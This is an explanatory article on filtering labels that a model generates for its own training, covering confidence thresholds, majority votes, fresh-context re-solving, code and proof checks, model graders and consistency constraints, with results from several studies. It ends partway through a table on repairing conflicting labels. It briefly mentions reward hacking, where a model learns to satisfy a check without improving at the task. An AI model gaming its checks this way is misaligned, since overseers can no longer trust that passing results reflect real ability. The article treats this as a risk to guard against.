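# Filtering the labels a model generates for its own training: validity checks and consistency constraints

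## What self-generated labels are and why they need filtering

A self-generated label, or pseudo-label, is a label that a machine-learning model assigns to an example and that its developers then use to train the same model or its successor. The practice is decades old in text classification. Large language models have widened its use, because one model can grade solutions, compare replies or answer questions millions of times. Some of the labels will be wrong, so they need filtering. A filter is any procedure that keeps, discards or changes self-generated labels before or during training.

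Suppose a model marks 1,000 proposed solutions to maths problems True or False, and its developers then train it on those labels as if a teacher had supplied them. If 700 of the labels are correct, the model also trains on 300 wrong ones, with some flawed solutions marked True and some sound ones marked False. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) treats this kind of noise as inherent in all self-training algorithms.

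Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ran a real version of this case with 2,560 training examples built on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Each example shows a question and a worked solution, followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and the model completes the sentence. They used base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not yet on instructions or preferences. They scored the results against gold labels, which a developer treats as correct because they come from a trusted outside source. To produce these labels for the maths task, they compared final answers with the reference answers and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the intermediate steps against the reference steps. So even the gold labels depended partly on a model's judgement, although that model was given the reference solution.

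### Why train a model on its own labels

The most obvious reason to use self-generated labels is the cost of human ones. According to Wen and colleagues, the chat versions of Llama 2 took nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements. Automatic checking avoids that expense in mathematics and code, where a program can compare answers or run tests, but there is no comparable check for creative writing or open-ended questions.

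The other reason is that people may be unable to judge the task. Wen and colleagues gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time. A model that learned from gold labels reached 80%, so human labels would have held it back. Wen and colleagues chose the task to study a skill in which models far outdo people, and did not aim to improve that skill. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, expect the difficulty to spread as chains of reasoning grow longer and tasks approach the limit of expert ability, where evaluators themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

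Self-generated labels contain nothing that the model did not put there. The usual explanation for why training on them can still help is that the model already has the knowledge but fails to apply it when simply asked. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, prompting a base model often did no better than guessing, while training on gold labels brought it to 78% on the maths verdicts. A few thousand True/False labels are presumably too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to perform a task it already has the knowledge for, without any gold labels. It has a precondition, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem: self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model's expectations are a good approximation to the process that generated the data. The labels will be poor on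 tasks where those expectations are far from that process.

Three kinds of label recur in this work. A verdict marks a claim as True or False, a preference picks the better of two replies, and an answer is the model's own response to a question, used as a training target. The boundaries are loose. For example, Wen and colleagues turned preferences into verdicts by wording them as claims ("Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B"). Each kind needs different checks because mistakes show up in different ways. Two verdicts can contradict each other by marking different answers to the same question True. A preference can flip when the developer swaps the order of the replies. A single answer can't be checked in either way, but the developer can sample many answers to the question and take the most frequent one, a majority vote.

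### The arithmetic of a filter

Let *p* be the share of labels that are correct before filtering. A correct False on a flawed solution counts towards *p* just as a correct True does. Let *a* be the rate at which the filter accepts correct labels and *b* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Coverage is the share of all labels that the filter keeps, and kept accuracy is the share of the kept labels that are correct:

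coverage = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

kept accuracy = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that 70% of the 1,000 verdicts are correct and that the filter accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 560 correct and 60 wrong verdicts pass, so coverage is 62% and kept accuracy is 90%. If the filter instead accepts 60% of the wrong verdicts, it adds 120 training examples, all of them wrong. Coverage rises to 74%, which looks like an improvement, but kept accuracy falls to 76%.

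Before filtering, the odds that a label is correct are *p*/(1 − *p*), here 7 to 3. Filtering multiplies those odds by *a*/*b*, the rate at which the filter accepts correct labels divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the filter discards data without making the remaining labels more accurate, however strict it looks. If *b* is higher than *a*, the remaining labels are less accurate than the original set.

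| Correct before filtering (*p*) | Correct labels accepted (*a*) | Wrong labels accepted (*b*) | Coverage | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% | 90% |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | 74% | 76% |
| 70% | 100% | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 10% | 31% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The filter in the third row keeps every correct label, but one in five of the labels it keeps is still wrong. The filter in the fourth row discards more than half of the correct labels and matches the first row's kept accuracy at half the coverage, which is often a good trade when unlabelled examples are easy to get. The last row uses the same filter as the first on a harder task, so kept accuracy on one dataset is no guide to kept accuracy on another.

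Estimating *a* and *b* in the formula requires a sample of gold labels, which are scarce, because the self-generated labels alone aren't enough. Also, *b* is an average, so it doesn't show whether the 60 wrong verdicts that pass the first filter are unrelated mistakes or one misconception repeated 60 times. The accuracy of the kept labels is 90% either way. A repeated misconception is a real danger when the filter amounts to asking the same model again, because the errors most likely to pass are the ones the model makes with confidence.

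### Confirmation bias

A developer can't simply add more data to make up for wrong labels, because training reinforces them. When a wrong label passes the filter, training raises the probability that the model assigns to it, and the model produces the same label with more confidence in the next round. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this overfitting to a network's own incorrect labels confirmation bias. It also weakens a filter that relies on confidence, because the model becomes more confident in its old errors, so *b* rises from one round to the next.

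Arazo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had gold labels for 500 images, labelled all the other training images itself, and revised those labels after every pass through the data. Its final validation error was 52.44%, compared with 11.40% when the same procedure started with 4,000 gold labels. A network trained on the 500 gold labels alone had a test error of about 44%. The settings of the two 500-label runs differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that unfiltered self-labelling was worse than not using the unlabelled images at all. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's confidence on the images it got wrong rose steeply during training.

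Two changes reduced the error with 500 gold labels to 13.68%. The first was mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images and the matching blends of their labels. The second was to include at least 16 gold-labelled images in every batch of 100, where random sampling would have included about one. Mixup without the extra gold labels only reduced the error to 32.10%. Unsupervised elicitation of language models can't use the second change, because it has no gold labels to add to the batch.

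Other work on images supports this. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse as gold labels get scarcer, and that better self-generated labels at the start of training improve the final result, probably because much of the overfitting happens early. In *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, Yan and Wang (2026) therefore begin training on a small set of the labels that look most reliable and add more each epoch. They set the same maximum number of labels for each class so that the classes with the most confident predictions don't dominate. They also note that without gold labels for validation, a developer can't tell when training has started to do harm and should stop.

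### Earlier forms of self-training

The simplest form of self-training has no filter. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) describes fitting a model to a small labelled set, running it on a large unlabelled set, assuming that its predictions are correct, and retraining on them. The paper adds that self-training was popular despite having "little theoretical support".

The best-known early system filtered its labels. Yarowsky's 1995 paper, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, describes a classifier that decides which sense of an ambiguous word a text is using, for instance whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. Out of 7,538 occurrences, he first labelled only the 188 that stood near "life" or "manufacturing". A classifier trained on those learned other words that indicated each sense, labelled the occurrences whose probability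 was above a threshold, and was retrained on the result. Labels that later fell below the threshold were removed. Yarowsky added a second check based on the fact that a word nearly always keeps one sense within a document (99.8% of the time in his hand-labelled data). He used it to correct stray labels and to withdraw all the labels in a document where the two senses were in serious dispute. Over twelve words, the system reached 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand labels. This comparison slightly favours self-training, because the hand-trained classifier did not use the document rule; without that rule, self-training from the same starting words reached 94.8%. Yarowsky noted that the rule could not help with the roughly half of occurrences that were alone in their document, and that a strong cue could become entrenched as a sign of the wrong sense.

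In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to recognise the home pages of university courses. One used the words on a page and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Both started from the same 12 labelled pages. In each round, each classifier added the labels it was most confident of to a shared training set. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 pages alone. Blum and Mitchell tested this on one dataset and called the results preliminary.

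Blum and Mitchell's theory, which has outlasted their experiment, assumes that the two sources of evidence are independent given the true class. One classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the other's training labels, which a learner can average out as long as the labels are somewhat better than chance. Blum and Mitchell conceded that real web pages are unlikely to meet this condition. A language model that checks its own labels is much further from meeting it, because whatever misled the model when it produced a label is still present when it checks that label.

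Lee brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2013 with *Pseudo-Label*, in which the network treats the class it scores highest as the true label and trains on it. The experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Arazo and colleagues later measured confirmation bias in this approach. With language models, the same network often generates the labels, checks them and trains on them. Yang and colleagues warn that training signals become more vulnerable to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

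First the model labels the examples, and the developer checks each label on its own. Next the developer checks labels jointly, using consistency constraints, which are rules that specify which combinations of labels on related examples cannot all be right. Labels that fail are revised, sometimes over many rounds, or dropped. Training then carries a risk of reward hacking, in which the model learns to satisfy the check without getting better at the task. Before anyone relies on the filter, it also needs to be tested against gold labels on at least a small sample, because *a* and *b* can be measured only there.

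## Checking each label on its own

### The model's own probability

The check that takes the least computation adds almost none, because a language model already computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. For a true-or-false verdict, the developer takes the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word and divides each by their sum. For a longer label, such as a written answer, developers usually use the average log-probability per token as the score, because multiplying the probabilities together would penalise long labels. The developer keeps the labels that score above a threshold.

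The score is the probability the model assigns to a label. It measures correctness only if the model is calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. In that case, the labels kept by a 90% threshold are at least 90% accurate overall. An uncalibrated model's scores can still rank the labels, and if the model is equally overconfident about all of them, the ranking is as good as a calibrated model's. The check fails when wrong labels score as high as correct ones.

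In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two speech-recognition models, Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, transcribe police radio from Baltimore and Chicago, about 24 hours per city, and then trained each model on its own transcripts. They discarded transcripts with an average log-probability below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. They took this threshold from Whisper's software, which retries any transcription that falls below it. For Qwen3-ASR in Baltimore, the filter removed 0.06 of 23.70 hours and left the word error rate of the training transcripts (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) at 39%. For Whisper in Chicago, it removed about 1.3 hours and cut the error rate from 62% to 41%, presumably because a few transcripts had run on far beyond what anyone said. A loose threshold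 can catch gross failures like these, but it did little about ordinary mistakes.

A threshold borrowed from another setting is a poor choice. The developer does better to plot the accuracy of the kept labels against coverage on a small gold sample and look for where the curve rises. Without gold labels, the developer can only set a coverage level, for example by keeping the top 25% of labels.

A strict threshold also leaves mostly easy examples. Under the standard training loss, the effect of training on a label is proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the model already gives that label. A label at 99% therefore has one-fiftieth the effect of a label at 50%, so the labels most likely to be right often change the model least. This matters less when the label took more computation than the response being trained, such as when a majority vote over long solutions supplies the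 target for a quick answer.

### Agreement among repeated samples

For questions with a definite answer, the developer can sample several solutions, take a majority vote, and score the winning answer by its share of the samples. This takes more computation than scoring a single solution by its probability, but unlike that probability, it accounts for the different ways a model can reach the same answer.

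*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) reports how accurate such labels are when the developer keeps all of them. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini was right 48.7% of the time with a single solution and 59.7% of the time with a majority vote, so voting alone still left about four in ten labels wrong. On the easier MATH-500, voting raised accuracy only from 87.3% to 89.2%.

MILES sorts problems by whether the model's sampled answers agree. If they do, the system treats the problem as solved and stores the reasoning steps as short instructions. If they don't, it retrieves stored instructions to guide a new attempt. The model's parameters never change. With this memory, GPT-4.1-mini reached 66.4% on AIME 2024 and 92.3% on MATH-500, so the solutions with agreeing answers were evidently good enough to be useful. These scores are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of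 those solutions, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain reusable steps.

Agreement measures how concentrated the model's answers are, so a consistent misconception will pass almost any threshold. Unanimity is also much weaker evidence for a True/False verdict than for a number, because it is more likely to happen by chance. A model guessing at random between True and False gives the same verdict three times out of three in a quarter of cases. With four options that falls to one in sixteen, and with free-form numerical answers it is close to zero.

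The number of samples limits how finely the developer can set the threshold. If the model's true rate for an answer is 60%, the share observed in ten samples has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a cut-off of 70% would admit many answers whose true rate is below it. A hundred samples reduce the standard error to about 5 points. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model varies its output. Near zero, the samples are almost identical. Using agreement as a training reward, rather than as a one-off filter, brings further problems, which a later section covers.

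### Asking again in a fresh context

Repeated samples share a prompt, so anything misleading in the prompt affects all of them. A stronger check is to have the model solve the question again without seeing its earlier reasoning, and then solve a reworded version.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, built their filter on this idea. Their model has no training questions at all. It starts from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra" and writes its own questions, each with a worked solution and a candidate answer. An ill-posed question can still come with a confident answer when the model writes both in one pass, so each item goes through a procedure they call pseudo-verification:

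1. The model solves the question in a fresh context at low temperature, without seeing its earlier solution. The result must match the candidate answer.
2. The model paraphrases the question, with an instruction to preserve its meaning, and solves the paraphrase under the same conditions. The result must match again.

The first step tests whether the answer depends on the context in which the model wrote the question. The second rejects questions whose answers change with the exact wording, often because the questions are ambiguous. An item must pass both steps, so there is no threshold to tune.

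A second filter, the consensus gate, then removes items that are too easy. The model in training, called the student, solves the question several times, and the gate drops the item if every attempt gives the candidate answer. Most filters treat such unanimous agreement as a reason to keep a label. The gate sets no lower limit on agreement, so it also keeps questions on which the student never reaches the candidate answer. Only pseudo-verification protects against wrong candidate answers.

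Sick and colleagues tested the filters on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model scored 37.5% before training and 42.7% after training on unfiltered items. Pseudo-verification raised the score to 45.4%, and adding the consensus gate raised it to 47.7%. The final score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs, so both gains look real, though small. The gate's 2.3-point gain supports the argument that easy examples waste training.

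The reason pseudo-verification helped is less clear. Sick and colleagues switched both filters off and replaced some candidate answers with wrong ones. With three-quarters of the answers replaced, the score fell only from 42.7% to 40.8%. The damage was small because the student learns to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of the model, which receives the solution and answer as a hint, rather than imitating the answer itself. With ordinary fine-tuning on the generated answers, the score fell much further, from 38.8% to 33.1%, which is below the untrained model's score.

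Replacing three-quarters of the answers thus lowered performance by less than pseudo-verification raised it, which suggests that the filter helped mostly by removing ill-posed questions. But the test may understate the harm from wrong answers. It replaced the final answers, so the copy may still have had a correct worked solution to follow, and in another ablation the worked solution was a more useful hint than the answer (45.8% against 44.6%).

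How much a second check adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose one fresh attempt reproduces 80% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. If a second attempt were independent of the first, 64% of correct labels and 9% of wrong ones would pass both, raising the ratio between the two rates from 2.7 to 7.1. If the second attempt always repeated the first, it would add nothing. Two attempts by the same model fall somewhere in between, and they are closest to repetition where the model is most consistently wrong. Sick and colleagues concede that the procedure measures self-consistency, so consistent errors still enter training.

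Rewording a question can also change its meaning and so cause the check to reject a correct label. In the version of the method for images, the model answers the same question about recoloured, rescaled and cropped copies of a picture, but not about mirrored copies, because mirroring changes the answer to any question about left and right. A developer who paraphrases text has to rely on the model to preserve the question's meaning.

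### Running code and checking proofs

In all the checks so far, the developer asks the model about its own output. When the label is a program or a formal proof, the developer can check it with software that doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

When the label is a program, the developer runs it on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes five random tests 59% of the time and twenty random tests 12% of the time, so running more tests makes the check stricter. Random tests can still miss a failure that only a rare input triggers. The check also loses most of its independence if the model writes the tests, because a model that misread the task can repeat the mistake in the expected results.

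A weaker version runs the program and compares only its final answer with the gold answer. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes this check for questions about pictures, where a language model writes a short program and separate vision software executes it. In one example, the question is whether a picture contains both ties and glasses. The program searches for "tie" and "glass", counts the results, and outputs "yes" if both counts are above zero. The search for "glass" could easily find a drinking glass, but the program would still give the right answer for every picture that has no tie. The check would then keep the flawed program as a training example. Flawed programs are especially likely to pass by luck on yes/no questions.

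A proof checker such as Lean is stricter. It verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, so it needs no threshold and almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives. If the model translated an informal problem into a slightly different or trivially easy statement, a valid proof of that statement does not show that the original problem is solved. Ordinary written proofs have no such checker, so the developer must rely on some kind of grader.

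### A separate grader

The simplest way to grade an answer is to prompt the same model to judge whether the answer is correct. This can only help if the model judges answers better than it produces them. The difference between these two abilities is called the generation-verification gap, a term introduced by Song and colleagues (2024).

Comparing a model's accuracy at grading directly with its accuracy at answering is misleading. If a model answers 25% of questions correctly, a grader that rejects every answer is right 75% of the time but useless as a filter. A better measure of the gap is the accuracy of the answers the grader accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers, which is positive exactly when the grader accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The gap should be wide for tasks like Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. It should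 be close to zero for plain facts, because a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then approve it.

Kato and colleagues trained a verifier using 200 questions with gold answers. The model first answered these questions, writing out its reasoning. The researchers marked each attempt "true" if its final answer matched the gold one and "false" otherwise, then trained a second copy of the model to predict the mark from the question, the reasoning and the answer. This verifier graded the model's attempts at about 100,000 questions without gold labels. The researchers kept the attempts it marked "true" with high confidence and trained the original model on them together with the 200 gold examples. The verifier's training marks assume that a correct answer implies correct reasoning, so they count lucky answers as "true", although Kato and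 colleagues present the verifier as a way to avoid that assumption.

Kato and colleagues measured the verifier's confidence by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over every word it could output next, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one word. Keeping only the tenth of attempts with the lowest entropy sharply raised the share that were correct. Ranking by the probability of the output word instead hardly changed that share, which they attribute to overconfidence. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because if the verifier put all its probability on "true" and "false", both measures would rank the attempts marked "true" in the same order. The difference must therefore come from probability on other words, and the advantage of entropy may depend on how the verifier formats its output.

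The table gives accuracy after training on different selections of the model's own attempts. The maths results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and the picture results are for Llama 3 8B writing programs as described above. For the three middle rows, the training data also includes the 200 gold examples.

| Training data | Maths problems | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 52.2% |
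| All attempts, unfiltered | 25.6% | 52.0% |
| Attempts the verifier marked "true" | 27.4% | 53.6% |
| Marked "true" with low entropy | 30.1% | 54.1% |
| Gold labels only (3,000 maths, 2,000 picture) | 30.6% | 54.5% |

Training on the filtered data nearly matched training on ten to fifteen times as many gold labels. But the maths test had only 500 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The procedure also used gold labels beyond the original 200, another 500 in maths and 891 in the picture task, to decide when to stop training and where to put the entropy cut-off. Kato and colleagues argue that judging is easier than generating but don't measure the gap, though the improvement from the second row to the third is consistent with their claim.

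An unrelated model can also check the labels without further training. Chaparala and colleagues told Llama 3 8B that it was reading police radio from a particular city and asked whether each transcript looked correct. They compared this judge with the log-probability threshold and with STAR, an earlier method that keeps most labels but gives less weight to doubtful words. They also built a perfect filter, which used human transcripts to discard every label with a word error rate above 20%. Developers without human transcripts couldn't use this filter, but it shows how much a better filter could achieve. The results below are for Qwen3-ASR, the stronger of the two speech models.

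| Filter | Baltimore: hours kept | Error in labels | Test error | Chicago: hours kept | Error in labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 36.1% | – | – | 34.4% |
| No filter | 23.7 | 39.4% | 36.0% | 23.9 | 35.6% | 31.5% |
| Log-probability | 23.6 | 39.4% | 35.6% | 23.9 | 35.9% | 31.5% |
| STAR | 23.6 | 38.9% | 37.2% | 22.3 | 33.4% | 31.9% |
| Language-model judge | 16.1 | 33.4% | 35.0% | 18.2 | 28.8% | 30.5% |
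| Perfect filter | 5.6 | 9.9% | 32.8% | 9.2 | 11.4% | 27.0% |

The judge was the best of the practical filters for Qwen3-ASR, but it achieved only about a third of the perfect filter's improvement over unfiltered training in Baltimore and less than a quarter in Chicago. For Whisper in Baltimore, training on the judged labels left the test error at 36.9%, the same as before any training. A judge that reads only text can reject nonsense, but it cannot tell when an officer said a different street name or number than the one in the label. This probably explains why a judge with 70 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion. A stricter prompt, with rules drawn from the judge's known mistakes, reduced the test error by only about half a percentage point.

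Repeating the procedure exposed the same weakness. By the third round in Baltimore, the judge kept 18.9 hours of labels, up from 16.1, but the error in those labels had risen from 33.4% to 36.6%. Chaparala and colleagues suggest that the transcripts were becoming more plausible without becoming more accurate.

Changing the source of the labels worked better in Baltimore, where Whisper and Qwen3-ASR were about equally accurate. Qwen3-ASR reached a test error of 33.7% when trained on Whisper's judged transcripts, compared with 35.0% when trained on its own transcripts. In Chicago, where Whisper was much less accurate, Qwen3-ASR did worse with Whisper's labels than with its own (32.6% against 30.5%). A second model makes different mistakes, which helps only if it doesn't make many more of them.

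### Purity against quantity

Every filter discards some data to get cleaner labels, and this isn't always worthwhile. For verdicts, a rough calculation helps show when it is. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the average signal in a label is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and the number of labels needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of that factor. So *n* noisy labels are worth about *n*(1 − 2*e*)² clean ones.

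In the earlier example, 70% of 1,000 verdicts are correct, and the filter accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The full set is worth about 160 clean labels and the filtered set about 400. If 95% of the verdicts were correct instead, the full set would be worth about 810 and the filtered set about 730. This filter stops helping when slightly more than 91% of the verdicts are correct. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, and it ignores the tendency of filters to keep easy examples, which would favour keeping more data.

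The published results fit this pattern fairly well. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StreamHear*, adapted a speech-recognition model to company earnings calls. A separate and more accurate teacher model, trained on human transcripts of similar calls, produced the labels. They ranked these by the teacher's average log-probability, trained the student on the top part together with the human transcripts, and measured the word error rate on two collections of calls:

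| Share of labels kept | Earnings-21 | Earnings-22 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.92% | 11.99% |
| 50% | 6.83% | 11.86% |
| 75% | 6.72% | 11.80% |
| 100% | 6.63% | 11.76% |

Discarding low-confidence labels never helped. The teacher's word error rate on the unlabelled Earnings-21 recordings was only 7.7%, so even a doubtful transcript was probably mostly right, and the student had most to learn from the hard recordings. Liu and colleagues conclude that the quantity of labels mattered more than their quality in this setting. Some of the gain from using more data may come from longer training, since every run made ten passes through its data and a larger set therefore meant more updates. The result is also a poor guide to self-labelling, where the teacher is no better than the student and the training data may include no human transcripts.

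Filtering also did little in Dong, Ye and colleagues' *CARPRT* (2026). The image classifier compares a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and CARPRT uses self-generated labels to weight each phrasing for each class. A confidence threshold that kept between 15% and 60% of the labels, depending on the dataset, changed average accuracy over six datasets from 66.4% to 66.5%. It raised accuracy by almost 3 percentage points on satellite images and lowered it by about 1.5 on textures. An entropy threshold gave no average gain either. Dong and colleagues did not train a model on these labels. They used them only in averages over many pictures, so individual mistakes had little influence. Their result is therefore weak evidence against filtering labels that serve as training targets.

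The police recordings are the opposite case. With more than a third of the words in the unfiltered labels wrong, a smaller, cleaner training set worked better than a larger one with more errors. When Chaparala and colleagues raised the perfect filter's maximum word error rate in Baltimore from 20% to 40%, the training data grew from 5.6 to 11.5 hours, but the test error rose from 32.8% to 33.9%.

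Strict filtering can also leave too few examples for training to help. When Kato and colleagues started from only about 9,000 unlabelled picture questions, the strict entropy cut-off left 338 examples, and training on them gave no improvement over the untrained model. Training on all 3,923 attempts that the verifier had accepted raised accuracy to 53.4%.

If unlabelled examples are easy to obtain, the developer can largely avoid the trade-off by labelling far more of them and filtering harder. In the maths task, the verifier accepted 3,440 attempts from 10,000 questions, and training on them gave a score of 27.2%. Starting from 100,000 questions and keeping only the highest-confidence attempts left 2,911 examples, and training on those gave 30.1%. The training sets were similar in size, so the difference in score, if it is more than noise, comes from which examples they contained. The larger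 run required ten times as much generation and grading.

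## Writing constraints between labels and repairing violations

When a developer checks labels one at a time, two labels that contradict each other can both pass. For the same word problem, a model might give "the answer is 50" a 90% chance of being True and "the answer is 5" a 70% chance. The developer can tell that at least one of those verdicts is wrong without knowing the answer. Consistency constraints catch such contradictions. Wen and colleagues write a constraint as a function that takes two examples with their labels and checks whether the labels are compatible. Examples linked by a constraint form a consistency group.

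### Deriving a constraint from the task

A constraint has to follow from something the developer knows about the task. If every question has a single right answer, two different answers to the same question cannot both be True. The developer still has to define "different", because a program that compares answers as text would count 0.5 and 1/2 as different and forbid labeling both True, even when both are correct. The rule also fails when a question has several right answers. Wen and colleagues state it for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but one of their sample questions asks for cities that get less rainfall than Boston, which has many true answers.

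The converse rule, that solutions with the same final answer must get the same label, is risky. In Wen and colleagues' maths task, the gold labels depend on the working as well as the answer, so two solutions that both end in 50 can have different gold labels. The rule would then force an error on one of them.

For preferences, the developer shows each pair of replies in both orders, which gives two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". In their main text, Wen and colleagues state that the two cannot both be True, which still allows both to be False, as they should be in a tie. Their worked example more strictly requires the two labels to differ, which forces a winner. Both versions catch a model that favours whichever reply comes first, because it would mark both claims True, but they miss a model that favours the longer reply, because the same reply is longer in both orders.

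A claim and its negation work like a strict mirrored pair if the negation is exact. "Profits rose" and "profits fell" are both False if profits stayed the same, so the developer needs "profits did not rise" as the negation.

Transitivity links three comparisons. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A function that takes only two comparisons at a time can't express this, since any two comparisons in a cycle are compatible. Gold labels can also violate transitivity. Suppose three annotators rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. If the gold labels come from majority votes, a developer who enforces transitivity will sometimes overwrite a correct label.

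### Counting what a constraint excludes

Twenty True/False labels can be combined in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If the twenty examples are ten mirrored pairs with exactly one True in each, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain. The looser rule, "not both True", leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The table gives the counts for single groups and shows whether an allowed labelling stays allowed when every label is flipped.

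| Constraint | Labellings allowed | Allowed after flipping every label? |
|---|---|---|
| Two different answers, not both True | 3 of 4 | Only if one of them is True |
| Four different answers, at most one True | 5 of 16 | Never |
| Mirrored pair, or claim and negation, exactly one True | 2 of 4 | Always |
| Three replies compared in pairs, no cycle | 6 of 8 | Always |
| Four replies compared in pairs, no cycle | 24 of 64 | Always |

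These counts overstate how much constraints help. The mirrored-pair rule excludes 99.9% of the possible labellings of ten pairs, but the accuracy of the remaining 1,024 ranges from 0% to 100% and averages 50%, the same as without the rule. The rule only helps when combined with a model that does better than chance.

How much a consistency constraint helps depends on how the model's mistakes are related. Suppose a model compares pairs of replies in both orders and is right 80% of the time in each order. If its mistakes in the two orders are independent, both labels are right for 64% of pairs, both are wrong for 4%, and the remaining 32% violate the constraint. Keeping only the consistent pairs retains 68% of them and raises accuracy to 94%. If the model instead makes every mistake in both orders, as it would when it favours longer replies, no pair violates the constraint and accuracy stays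 at 80%.

Constraints also differ in which degenerate labellings they exclude. "At most one True" rules out labelling every answer True but allows labelling every answer False. If each question has four answers and only one is right, labelling them all False is 75% accurate but doesn't identify the right answer. "Exactly one True" excludes both labellings.

### Which side is True

If a labelling satisfies the constraint that exactly one of each pair is true, so does its exact opposite. Transitivity has the same problem, because a ranking remains transitive when every preference is reversed. A procedure that relied only on these constraints could divide the examples correctly and still label the wrong half "True".

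If the developer knows that the labels follow a single property but doesn't know its direction, two candidate labellings remain. Only one bit of information is missing, and a single gold label can identify the better labelling. Without knowing that the labels share a property, the developer needs a separate bit for each pair, or ten bits for ten pairs. A single gold label is also unreliable when the labels are imperfect. If the better labelling is 80% accurate, choosing by one random gold label gives the wrong labelling 20% of the time. Choosing by the majority of seven gold labels reduces this to about 3%.

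Wen and colleagues compared their algorithm with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a 2022 method that uses logical consistency to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. The CCS training objective doesn't determine which output means True, so they followed the method's inventors in computing accuracy both ways and reporting the higher figure, which requires gold labels. When a developer prompts a language model instead, which output means True usually depends on what the model has learned about words like "True" and "harmless". One of Wen and colleagues' illustrations uses the claim "lying is more harmless than honesty", the reverse claim, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests. A labelling that favours honesty and correct code satisfies the constraints, and so does its opposite, but the model's own probabilities favour the first.

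The constraint "at most one of four is True" is enough on its own to expose a flip of every label. Each of the five labellings it allows has zero or one True, so flipping every label gives four or three Trues, which the constraint rejects. A group of three different answers is also enough, but a group of two isn't, because True-False becomes False-True, which is still allowed.

### Repairing a violation

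When labels conflict, the developer can change some of them or throw some away. Wen and colleagues change them in the large-scale version of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), their algorithm for finding a coherent label set. In each consistency group, the algorithm keeps the label the model gives the highest probability and changes the others to fit it. In a mirrored pair, that label determines the other. If the model's most probable label, at 90%, is True for "A is better than B", then "B is better than A" becomes False, even if the model also gave it a high probability of being true on its own.

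The procedure doesn't always enforce "at most one True". If the most confident label in the group is False, it is compatible with any labels on the other answers, so two Trues can remain. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who tested simpler alternatives to ICM in a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, avoided this by giving True only to the answer with the highest confidence, provided the model leaned towards True for it at all, and marking the rest False.

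Repair makes the labels less accurate when the most confident label is wrong. Suppose a model judges three different answers to one question, and only the second is right. It gives the first a 0.9 probability of being True, the second 0.7, and the third 0.2.

| Treatment | First (wrong) | Second (right) | Third (wrong) | Labels kept | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as they are | True | True | False | 3 | 2 |
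| Repair by the most confident label | True | False | False | 3 | 1 |
| Discard the two conflicting labels | – | – | False | 1 | 1 |
| Discard the whole group | – | – | – | 0 | – |

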